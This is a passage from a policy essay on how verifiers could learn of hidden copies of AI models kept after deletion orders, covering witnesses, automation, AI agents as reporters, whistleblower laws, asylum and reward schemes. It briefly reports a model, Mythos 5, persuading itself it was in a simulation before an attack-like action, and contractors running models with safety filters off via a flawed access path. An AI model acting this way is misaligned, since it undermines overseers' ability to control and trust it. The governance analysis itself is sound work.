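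The contributor counts are a poor guide to who could keep a copy of a model, because they count the people who built it. A contributor may have cleaned data or written tests without being able to download the weights. An administrator who manages backups, or someone who joined the company after the paper came out, could copy the whole model without being listed as a contributor. The Llama 3 paper lists 529 contributors, but Meta released the weights for download, so there is no useful upper limit on how many people could have a copy.

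### Stored copies and running copies

Portnoy contrasts a large missile force, which thousands of people would know about, with a few suitcase warheads, which a small group could hide. This contrast helps show what kind of problem a hidden copy is.

A dormant copy resembles the suitcase warheads, but it is even harder to discover by asking people, because whoever hid it may be the only one who knows about it. Portnoy's small group had to include scientists who could put a warhead together, and any of them might have talked.

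A report of a hidden copy also leaves less time to respond than a report made during research or production, where Portnoy expected citizen reporting to work best. This is because a deletion order usually arrives after the developer has finished the model.

Once someone starts to run the copy, more people are likely to find out. Somebody has to keep the software working, and whoever kept the copy presumably has a purpose that involves others, such as customers, colleagues or a government. New witnesses can appear for as long as the copy stays in use, and unlike someone who saw only the original copying, they know about its current use.

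The more users a hidden copy has, the more it resembles Portnoy's large arsenal. A copy that serves a few people from a few servers might have only a handful of witnesses. Offering the same model to the public would take far more chips, and the customers would know about it.

Small-scale use of a model can come to light through an outsider, as happened in the spring of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software connect to a model. They used it to run Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The access path stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which closed it the same day.

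Nobody took any weights, and the models ran on a service that Anthropic controlled, so a hidden copy on someone else's machines would have been harder to stop. Still, even though only a few people were misusing the models, somebody told the company. Nobody can know how many similar groups have gone unreported.

Continued training is much closer to the large arsenal, and having to evade the verifier's monitoring devices adds to the number of people who would know about it. To defeat those devices at the hardware level, a developer would probably need specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that there were perhaps 100 to 200 such researchers in the United States, including graduate students, and that the few groups that are very good at attacking hardware know each other. Another estimated that Europe had at least 200. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might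 be able to identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report. This does not help with a dormant copy, because a developer can hide one without tampering with a chip monitor.

### How automation removes witnesses

Developers may soon need far fewer people to train a model. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development is done by its own model, Claude. The company used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where no human is involved. At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per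 cent of the work was at level 3 or above.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that a level 5 AI system could identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached that level. If a developer used a level 5 system to break a shutdown order, the person who gave the instruction might be the only one who knew. At level 4, a supervisor still knows what the task is, but one supervisor can oversee work that used to occupy a team, any member of which might have reported a violation.

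The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which, according to Anthropic, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would divide the workforce by between 100 and 1,000. If the same had applied to Llama 3, the number of contributors would have been between

529 ÷ 100 ≈ 5 and 529 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.5,

or in practice between one and five people.

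This calculation assumes that automation reduces every kind of work equally, which is unlikely. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still lead, oversee AI systems, and build and maintain data centres. A forbidden training run would still use a great deal of electricity. But a maintenance worker who replaces a faulty chip may be unable to tell whether it was running a forbidden project or a lawful one. AI is taking over the jobs of the researchers and engineers who could tell, so the remaining witnesses would be less likely to meet Portnoy's condition that they recognise a violation.

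Anthropic's figures measure shares of work, not numbers of people, so they do not show that there are already fewer potential witnesses. An increase to 26 per cent does not mean that a quarter of them have gone. The company also compiled the figures itself, from internal records such as Slack messages.

Employees seem to see only a little of what AI systems do. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity each week, and people looked at about 50 of those. The transcripts could be a better record than a colleague's memory, but the developer holds them.

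Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. If the plan goes ahead, these evaluators would be well placed to notice continued training or a model still running on the company's machines, but they would have little chance of noticing a copy on someone's private drive.

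### AI systems as reporters

If AI agents do the work that people used to do, they could perhaps do the reporting too. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a rule might require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. They recognise that people could remove this behaviour, or never build it in, but point out that whoever did so would become a witness. However, doing this might take only one or two people, whom the developer could choose for their loyalty.

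It is also unclear how an agent would get its report to the verifier. An employee can phone from home, but an agent has only the connections its developer provides. Anthropic passes every action its agents attempt through an automated safety monitor, which blocks about one in 47,000. This is sensible, but a developer that was breaking an order could use the same kind of system to block messages to the verifier. A reporting scheme for agents would need a channel the developer could not control, and the developer would have good reasons to resist one, since an agent could also leak trade secrets through it.

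Agents could also produce many false alarms. Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If agents wrongly reported a violation once in every million decisions, the verifier would receive over 1,000 false reports a month from that company alone. Agents can also miss real violations. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which Mythos 5 correctly recognised that an action would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

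Agents are unlikely to help much with dormant copies. An agent that managed storage logs might notice an unusual transfer, but a person can make a private copy without involving one. The verifier also could not rely on the hidden model to report itself, because whoever has the weights can retrain it not to.

*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more limited proposal, for agents that obey instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. These agents would refuse such instructions but would not have to report anyone. The proposal covers agents that governments use, not those that private companies use, and it depends on solving technical and legal problems that are still open. A developer could also remove the refusals, just as it could remove a habit of reporting.

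Even so, having AI agents refuse forbidden work looks more practical than having them report it. Refusing requires no outside channel and reveals no secrets, and an agent that refuses by mistake delays a task without accusing anyone. Refusal could also bring back some of the human witnesses that automation removes. If a company's agents refused to continue a forbidden training run, its managers would have to recruit engineers to do the work, and any of those engineers could report it.

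## Protecting the person who reports

Ruth, a hypothetical storage engineer, works for an AI developer in San Francisco. In November 2026 a federal court orders the company to delete a model, and the company gives the court a list that it swears covers every place that held a copy. In December, while closing old backup accounts, Ruth finds one that is not on the list. It holds 1.3 terabytes of files whose checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) match those of the deleted weights.

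Ruth owns shares in the company that she cannot yet sell, and she signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined. Only she and her manager use the backup account, so if inspectors ask about it next week, the manager will know that she reported it, even if her report was anonymous. She needs to know what legal protection she would have once the company works out that she was the source.

The United States has no single whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Federal protection for private employees mostly depends on the type of wrongdoing they report, such as securities fraud. Ruth would therefore look first to two California laws: section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which is the general whistleblower statute, and SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026. A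 colleague in Europe could use the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which also covers breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, had not passed Congress by the start of December.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Employees | A suspected breach of a statute, rule or regulation | A government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the breach | Lost pay, damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation |
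| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee who can act | A court order against the retaliation, and legal fees |
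| EU directive with the AI Act | Current and former workers, the self-employed, and staff of contractors and suppliers | A breach of the AI Act or of other listed EU law | The company's own channel or a public authority, and the press in limited cases | Compensation and temporary court orders, under each country's law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law related to AI, a failure to deal with a serious danger, or a security lapse that could let someone take advanced AI | A regulator, the Attorney General, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can act | The job back, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

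### California's two laws

Ruth's best protection is the general statute, which is not specific to AI. It covers her whatever her job is, even if she is wrong, as long as she has reasonable cause for her belief. She might be wrong about the copy, because the court could have let the company keep one for investigators, much as the *AI Kill Switch Act* would require, without anyone telling the storage team.

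The statute's wording could still cause trouble, because it refers to breaches of statutes, rules and regulations but does not mention court orders. The company's lawyers might argue that disobeying a judge is none of these. Ruth's lawyers would reply that a federal statute lets judges punish disobedience as contempt, and that anyone who knowingly swore to a false list committed perjury. She would be wise to report both that the copy exists and that the list is wrong. A Commerce Department order under export-control law would be simpler, because Congress has explicitly made it unlawful to violate one.

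If the company dismisses Ruth, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule favours employees, but retaliation is still hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and said her objections were not a reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone who still works there.

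SB 53 looks more relevant to Ruth but probably helps her less. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but Ruth's job is to keep backups working. She could argue that guarding the weights is part of managing safety risks, since the law's list of critical safety incidents includes a theft of weights that causes death or injury. But she would have to make this argument after losing her job, and a technician who only replaces disks would have a weaker case.

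Ruth's report might also fall short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, storing a model can create such a risk, but Ruth would still have to explain how files that nobody is running might cause that much harm. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer broke the act's own rules, for instance by misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but disobeying a deletion order does not in itself break them.

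SB 53 therefore suits a safety researcher worried about a new model, while storage and backup staff have to rely mainly on the older statute.

### A colleague in Europe

Suppose the undeclared copy is in Dublin and a contractor's employee finds it. The EU directive protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, so it would cover him if he has reasonable grounds to believe that what he reports is true. If his employer later treats him badly, a court will presume that this was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

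The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Under that act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Anyone who reports that a model is still on sale after an order to withdraw it is reporting a breach. It is harder to show that keeping a dormant copy is a breach, because a company can withdraw a model from the market without deleting it. The contractor's employee might have a better case if a data-protection authority had ordered the deletion, since the directive also covers breaches of data-protection law.

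The directive is the only one of these four laws that sometimes protects a person who goes to the press. It protects him if the authorities fail to act within a set period, usually three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. He can also go straight to the press when someone may hide or destroy the evidence, or when the authority may be colluding with the company. Both exceptions fit a hidden copy well, because its owner could move it in minutes.

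### The bill before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would give Ruth up to three grounds for a protected report: the company has broken federal law in connection with AI, it may have failed to deal with a "substantial and specific danger", and it may have left advanced AI where someone could steal it.

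The details could still exclude Ruth. The clause on theft covers only systems at or near the state of the art, so an old model might not qualify. If a California court had issued the order, disobeying it would not necessarily break federal law, and she would have to rely on the danger or the risk of theft.

She would also have to choose the recipient carefully. Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Such an organisation might well be the verifier, but the whistleblower bill does not list private auditors among those an employee may report to, so Ruth should send the same information to a government agency.

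She also should not copy the files as proof. The bill protects only a "lawful act", and she would be creating a second undeclared copy. With the account name, the checksums and the date, inspectors would know where to look.

If the company retaliated, Ruth would complain to the Secretary of Labor. After 180 days without a final decision, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but it borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law that gives employees only 90 days to complain, so she could lose her case by waiting.

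The bill would double her back pay. If Ruth earned $250,000 a year and was out of work for eighteen months, she would receive

2 × 1.5 × $250,000 = $750,000,

plus interest, damages and legal fees. This might not cover what she lost if her shares were worth $2 million, unless a court counted them as part of her damages.

The bill has many supporters but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's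 *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Congress had not finished the defence bill by December 1 either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export limits to the bill, which might leave less room for other additions. If the whistleblower text does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and several of them sponsored the Senate bill, so it may well return.

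Congress could also weaken California's existing protections. Saxena reports that the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, which might displace SB 53's whistleblower rules. Lau and colleagues describe a newer version that would override only less strict state laws. Either version would affect Ruth less than it would a safety researcher, because her main protection is a general employment law.

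### Contracts that discourage reports

Ruth's confidentiality agreement probably forbids her to tell outsiders where the company keeps its backups. When she leaves, the company may also ask her to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. She could break that promise just by repeating something already public.

OpenAI's exit agreements showed how much pressure such contracts can put on employees. In May 2024 the press revealed that the company was telling departing employees to sign broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. After the coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

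In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They said confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another company could write similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower. But an employee who receives a lawyer's letter does not know how a court would rule, and the cost of finding out may keep her quiet.

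Since then, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making reports that the general statute protects. Ruth may not be a covered employee, but the general statute forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent staff from reporting violations to the government, so her confidentiality agreement should not stop her from telling an agency about the copy. A separate federal law protects her against trade-secret claims if she tells an official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law.

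The pending bill would go further by preventing contracts from waiving an employee's rights under it and companies from forcing her into arbitration before she sought relief. But neither the bill nor California's general statute gives her a right to talk to a newspaper, so a non-disparagement agreement could still restrict what a former employee says in public.

### Is ordinary law enough?

Bullock and Arnold consider the clause on dangers the most important part of the bill. They imagine a company whose tests show that its new model could plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, misrepresents the test results and releases the model. It is uncertain whether any of this is illegal, so an employee who tells the government might have no protection.

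A court has ordered Ruth's employer to delete the model, and she has found a copy. Whether her employer obeyed the order is a fairly simple question, and older laws on reporting illegality can deal with it. She does not need to answer the harder question of what the model might do, or persuade anyone that it is dangerous.

Some of those laws are quite strong. Under one federal statute, anyone who deliberately harms a person's employment because she gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime can go to prison for up to ten years. Most cases under the statute don't involve AI. Ruth cannot bring a prosecution herself, and a prosecution would not get her job back, but the risk of one might make her manager hesitate to dismiss her.

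New legislation on shutdown orders would strengthen her position further, even if it did not mention whistleblowers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. An employee who reported that her company had ignored such an order would clearly be reporting a violation of law.

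The argument therefore works for Ruth. The federal bill would still help her, mainly by offering larger remedies and clearer rules on contracts. But she is an employee, she lives in California, the files are unclassified, and the government wants to know about them. Many people who might find a hidden copy do not meet all four conditions.

### Where ordinary law stops

Much of what governments ask of AI developers is voluntary. In June 2026, the month of the directive to Anthropic, the Trump administration merely asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, as Lau and colleagues report. An employee who knew that Anthropic had secretly broken its licence terms could have reported a violation of law, but one who knew that OpenAI had ignored the request might have had nothing illegal to report, unless the company had also lied to officials or investors. An employee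 of a developer that promised to delete a model and kept it would be in the same position. The clause on unanswered dangers matters a great deal for promises like these, though a dormant copy might not seem dangerous enough to satisfy it.

Contractors have weaker protection in California. If Ruth were self-employed, the general statute would probably not cover her. If she worked for a storage company, the statute would protect her against her own employer, but the developer might cancel the storage company's contract. The federal bill covers independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work. It is unclear whether this would include a developer that pays Ruth's company instead of her. New York gives independent contractors stronger protection, and its general statute also protects reports of some dangers that are not illegal.

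An engineer on a work visa risks losing her right to live in the country as well as her job. Holders of the common H-1B visa usually have at most 60 days after losing their job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The bill allows the Labor Department 180 days before an employee may sue. Winning two years later would help her little if she had already moved her family abroad.

Foreign staff might also incriminate themselves by reporting. If one of Anthropic's foreign engineers had found an undeclared copy of Mythos 5 by opening it while the June directive was in force, her report might have revealed that she had received restricted technology. Whistleblower laws may not protect employees who work overseas, because American courts generally presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has clearly said so.

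Classified work creates different risks. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that in early May the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on highly classified networks. An engineer who found an undeclared copy there could commit a serious crime by describing it to a verifier who lacks a security clearance. The bill would not protect her, since it covers only lawful acts. She could go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but neither is obliged to tell the verifier.

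Existing law protects many employees of federal contractors who report illegality connected with a contract, but it excludes work for intelligence agencies. Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to take up a separate bill that would expand protections for contractors, according to the Congressional Record.

The hardest case is a government that wants the copy kept. Suppose a treaty body orders every member state to delete a class of models, and Ruth's government secretly tells her employer to save one for the armed forces. Every outside recipient in the federal bill is an American official or a member of Congress, which leaves out the treaty body. The people Ruth could safely tell might already know about the copy, and she could go to prison for telling the foreigners who need to know. Ossietzky and Vanunu faced much the same problem, which no employment law would have solved.

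### Asylum in a superintelligence treaty

The draft superintelligence treaty is a proposal for states to agree not to build AI far more capable than people. One of its articles would protect whistleblowers, including by offering them asylum. Clark and Sohn included a similar offer in their 1950s disarmament plan.

Asylum could protect Ruth from prosecution at home, which a labour court cannot do. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. Ruth's government could say it was prosecuting her under an ordinary secrecy law, and another country might accept this and send her home. A treaty could avoid this by requiring member states to give asylum to anyone who faces punishment for reporting a violation.

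Ruth would still have to get out of the country, which was Portnoy's worry too, and a government hiding a copy would have good reason to take her passport. Leaving may not be enough to protect her, as Vanunu found. Her parents and children would also need protection, because her government could punish them in her place.

An asylum clause also gives verifiers a reason to doubt reports, because a few people who have no other way to emigrate might falsely report a hidden copy. States could reduce this risk by offering temporary shelter to anyone with a plausible report and permanent residence once the verifier had confirmed it. However, an honest report can be impossible to confirm, for instance because someone moved the drive. If the host state could send Ruth home whenever inspectors found nothing, she might decide not to speak.

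The article would also need support in national law. American courts do not automatically enforce every treaty, so Congress would probably have to add the treaty body to the list of those an employee may report to, and create an exception to the secrecy laws. A government that intended to keep a copy of the AI would have little reason to seek these changes.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

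These laws rest on the idea that people keep quiet because they fear retaliation. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what happened to people who did speak. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each one, the researchers usually spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 pieces of information.

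Many of the results are ranges because the sources were incomplete. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers definitely suffered retaliation and another three may have, which gives a range of 57 to 67 per cent. Employers unjustly dismissed at least six people. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Four people received death threats, and three of them worked for private companies.

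Ruth resembles the people in the sample in several ways. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they exposed, and most organisations had more than 10,000 employees. About 80 per cent of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing, which is relevant to Ruth, an engineer who made a backup before she understood what it was for.

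At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. People like to describe their own motives in moral terms, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and recording a motive only when they had good evidence. At least a third of the whistleblowers also held a grudge. The two motives can go together, so a verifier should not dismiss Ruth's report because she dislikes her manager.

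Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43 per cent of the whistleblowers before they spoke. At least 47 per cent had worried about the social consequences, and at least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act. The true figures could be much higher, because the sources often contained no information about these worries. A ban on retaliation addresses only some of these worries. Ruth's colleagues could still avoid having lunch with her, and Beri and Baker note that the AI industry is small and close-knit.

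Only four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker think the number is low mostly because of how they chose the sample, since newspapers prefer stories that name the whistleblower, and perhaps also because of the stress whistleblowers were under. They still recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports.

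Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, although at least 83 per cent eventually went outside. In 80 per cent of cases the wrongdoing was continuing, often for years, so an internal complaint did not necessarily destroy the evidence. But if Ruth first tells her manager about a hidden copy, he may be able to move the weights elsewhere and delete the backup account the same afternoon. None of the laws discussed here requires her to report internally first, and a verifier could ask the court to make the company tell its staff this.

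Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, that nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, and that all of the whistleblowers are well known. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of notable cases, the 17 known instances of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 per cent. People whose reports led nowhere, or whose employers dealt with the matter quietly, are unlikely to appear on the lists.

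The sample also contains nobody who kept silent. The researchers looked for information about colleagues who knew and said nothing, but what they found was too patchy to publish. A verifier therefore cannot use their figures, or the cases of Ossietzky and Vanunu, to estimate how likely a witness is to report or how many more people would have come forward with better legal protection.

Beri and Baker recommend more than a ban on retaliation. They want the authorities to enforce the ban before employees have to sue, and to offer witness protection when someone threatens violence. They suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to people who help with criminal investigations. They also favour financial rewards, and an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. Ruth could use that service first, because she still does not know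 whether the court allowed the company to keep a copy.

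## Paying for reports of hidden copies

In 1961 Leo Szilard proposed a tax-free reward of $1 million (about $11 million in 2026 prices) for anyone who exposed a violation of a disarmament treaty. As Rotblat describes the scheme, the accused government would pay the reward and get it back if the information later proved invalid. The informant would presumably receive the money early enough to pay for a new life abroad, but would be unlikely to return it after emigrating and spending it.

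Rotblat would have paid informants' expenses but was doubtful about paying them more. He accepted that money might sometimes help, but he thought people should report out of moral obligation, and he worried that rewards would encourage false reports. He suggested that the authority ignore anonymous reports, check whether each informant was acting in good faith before acting on a report, and perhaps punish deliberate lies.

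We now have far more experience of paying informants than when either man wrote. Most of it comes from the United States, and most of the schemes pay them a share of a fine.

### How existing schemes set the award

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects because of their information, if the penalties exceed $1 million. In the year to September 2024 it received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 people, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. Those 47 people shared roughly $255 million, an average of about $5.4 million each, although a few very large awards raise that average.

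One award for every 530 tips is weaker support for Rotblat's worry than it looks, because the other tips were not all false. The SEC often pays years after it receives a tip, and an accurate tip earns nothing if the penalties fall short of $1 million. Two people also sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips, according to the SEC's annual report, and a verifier could block people who did the same.

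Ships' crews have more in common with Ruth. A ship must separate oil from its waste water before discharging the water, and its engineers must record this in an oil record book. Some engineers pump the oily waste overboard through a hidden pipe and falsify the book. There is no inspector on board, so the only witnesses are usually other members of the crew. Under the US Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, a judge may give up to half of the fine to whoever provided information that led to a conviction. Prosecutors often charge the shipping company with presenting a false record book in an American port, because the pollution happened outside American waters. A developer that swears to an incomplete list of copies commits a similar offence.

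These awards can be large relative to a sailor's pay. In 2007 a court gave twelve crew members of the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group $437,500 each. If one of them earned $25,000 a year, that was seventeen and a half years' pay. Ruth, who earns $250,000, would need almost $4.4 million to receive as many years' pay.

Unlicensed software is the closest analogue to a hidden copy of an AI model. It is as easy to copy as model weights, and the people who know about it mostly work for the company that uses it. BSA, a trade group for software companies, has advertised rewards of up to $1 million in the United States since 2007. When an informant names a business, BSA's lawyers typically ask the business to audit its own computers and then negotiate a settlement. BSA can choose to give the informant a share, but most settlements are far too small for that share to approach $1 million.

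BSA can rely on self-audits because a business usually runs unlicensed software on many machines and has to show a licence for each one. A verifier who asked a developer to audit itself would give it time to move a drive holding a hidden copy. BSA also publishes little about how many extra reports its rewards attract or how many turn out to be wrong, which limits what a verifier can learn from its long experience.

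### The chip-smuggling bill

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, would use the SEC's approach to enforce export controls, mainly to catch people who smuggle advanced AI chips to China. The Secretary of Commerce could pay an informant 10 to 30 per cent of the fine the government collects, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Foreigners could also claim an award, and people who submitted a joint report would split theirs equally.

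The bill contains several precautions against bad reports. To be paid, an informant would have to give the information under penalty of perjury. She could report anonymously, for instance through a lawyer, but the department could require her name before paying her. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and it could ban anyone who had sent in several reports that were not credible.

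Compliance staff and internal auditors generally could not collect an award for what they learned in those roles. One exception covers an employee who tells the company first and then waits at least 120 days. That wait would be a poor rule for hidden copies, because the people who supervise a deletion are among those most likely to notice that something is missing, and the company could move a copy on the first afternoon of the wait. A more useful exception for them applies when the informant reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation, which a company that conceals weights from a verifier probably is.

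The bill covers breaches of orders and licences issued under export-control law. If it had been in force in June 2026, an Anthropic employee who knew that the company had sent Mythos 5 abroad without a licence could have claimed an award. Ruth could not claim one, because the deletion order came from a court and was not issued under export-control law.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which tracks the bill, lists its latest status as "held at the desk", meaning that it is waiting in the House and has not gone to a committee. A House committee approved a separate version in April by 43 votes to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other chip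 bills to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The reward bill is not among them, so it will probably need its own vote before this Congress ends in early January.

Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026) warns that, for now, reporting an export-control violation does not automatically bring a reward. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes two other ways to get paid: the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud involving federal money, and a Justice Department pilot programme for reports of corporate crime. Ruth would struggle to qualify under either by reporting an undeclared backup.

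Past export cases suggest how much informants could receive under the bill. In July 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems over exports to restricted Chinese organisations, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Under the bill, an informant who exposed that case could have received between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. But the department completed 53 administrative cases that fiscal year, with total penalties of about $108 million. If the total includes Cadence, as the dates suggest, the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000, and an informant in a typical one would have received $25,000 to $75,000. Employees deciding whether to report can rarely tell whether their case would lead to a large penalty or a typical one.

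### What the studies found

The best-known evidence that paying whistleblowers works comes from health care. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent of those in other industries. Because the government pays for much of American health care, employees in the industry can often use the False Claims Act to get a share of the money the government recovers. The study found no sign that frivolous cases were more common in health care.

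We cannot safely attribute the whole gap to money, because health care differs from other industries in other ways too, and the data omit frauds that nobody exposed. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems but have much lower stakes. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, describes an experiment in which participants could report a manager whose fraud harmed other people. Rewards made them more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. Wallmeier's 2023 review of such experiments, which Beri and Baker cite in support of rewards, also found that money increases reporting, but the experiments had mixed results on whether it displaces moral motives.

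The size of the reward may also matter. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave more than 2,000 employees hypothetical cases of illegal conduct at work. Money had the most influence on people who did not find the conduct morally offensive, and a small reward could be worse than none. This suggests that an engineer who thinks the hidden model is dangerous might report it without being paid, while a colleague who thinks the deletion order was foolish might need a large payment. A few thousand dollars could discourage the first engineer without persuading the second.

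*Whistleblower Protection* (2020), by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, offers some experimental support for Rotblat's worry. Participants played employers, employees and prosecutors. When employees could easily obtain protection from dismissal, they made more true reports but also more false ones, so prosecutors investigated less. Stricter rules, which tied protection to the facts, reduced the problem. The experiment tested job protection, not cash, but a similar effect seems likely if informants can be paid even when they are wrong.

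Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm to compliance unless they succeed. They draw on work by the economist Yehonatan Givati, who argues that companies have less reason to obey the law if they expect to be fined either way. A whistleblower office that filters out false reports can therefore tolerate many of them.

This is a good answer for fines, but a verifier also uses reports as evidence, and each credible false report makes the others less informative. In the earlier example, the chance of a true report was 30 per cent and the chance of a false one was 2 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 15. Suppose a large reward raises these chances to 50 and 10 per cent. The ratio falls to 5, and a report raises the verifier's estimate from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent instead of 63.

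The reward may still be worthwhile. If a verifier supervises 100 deletion orders and ten developers keep a copy, the reward raises the number of true reports from three to five and the number of false ones from about two to nine. The verifier finds two more copies and carries out about seven more useless searches. For a model that could do serious damage, this tradeoff seems worth making.

### A percentage or a fixed sum

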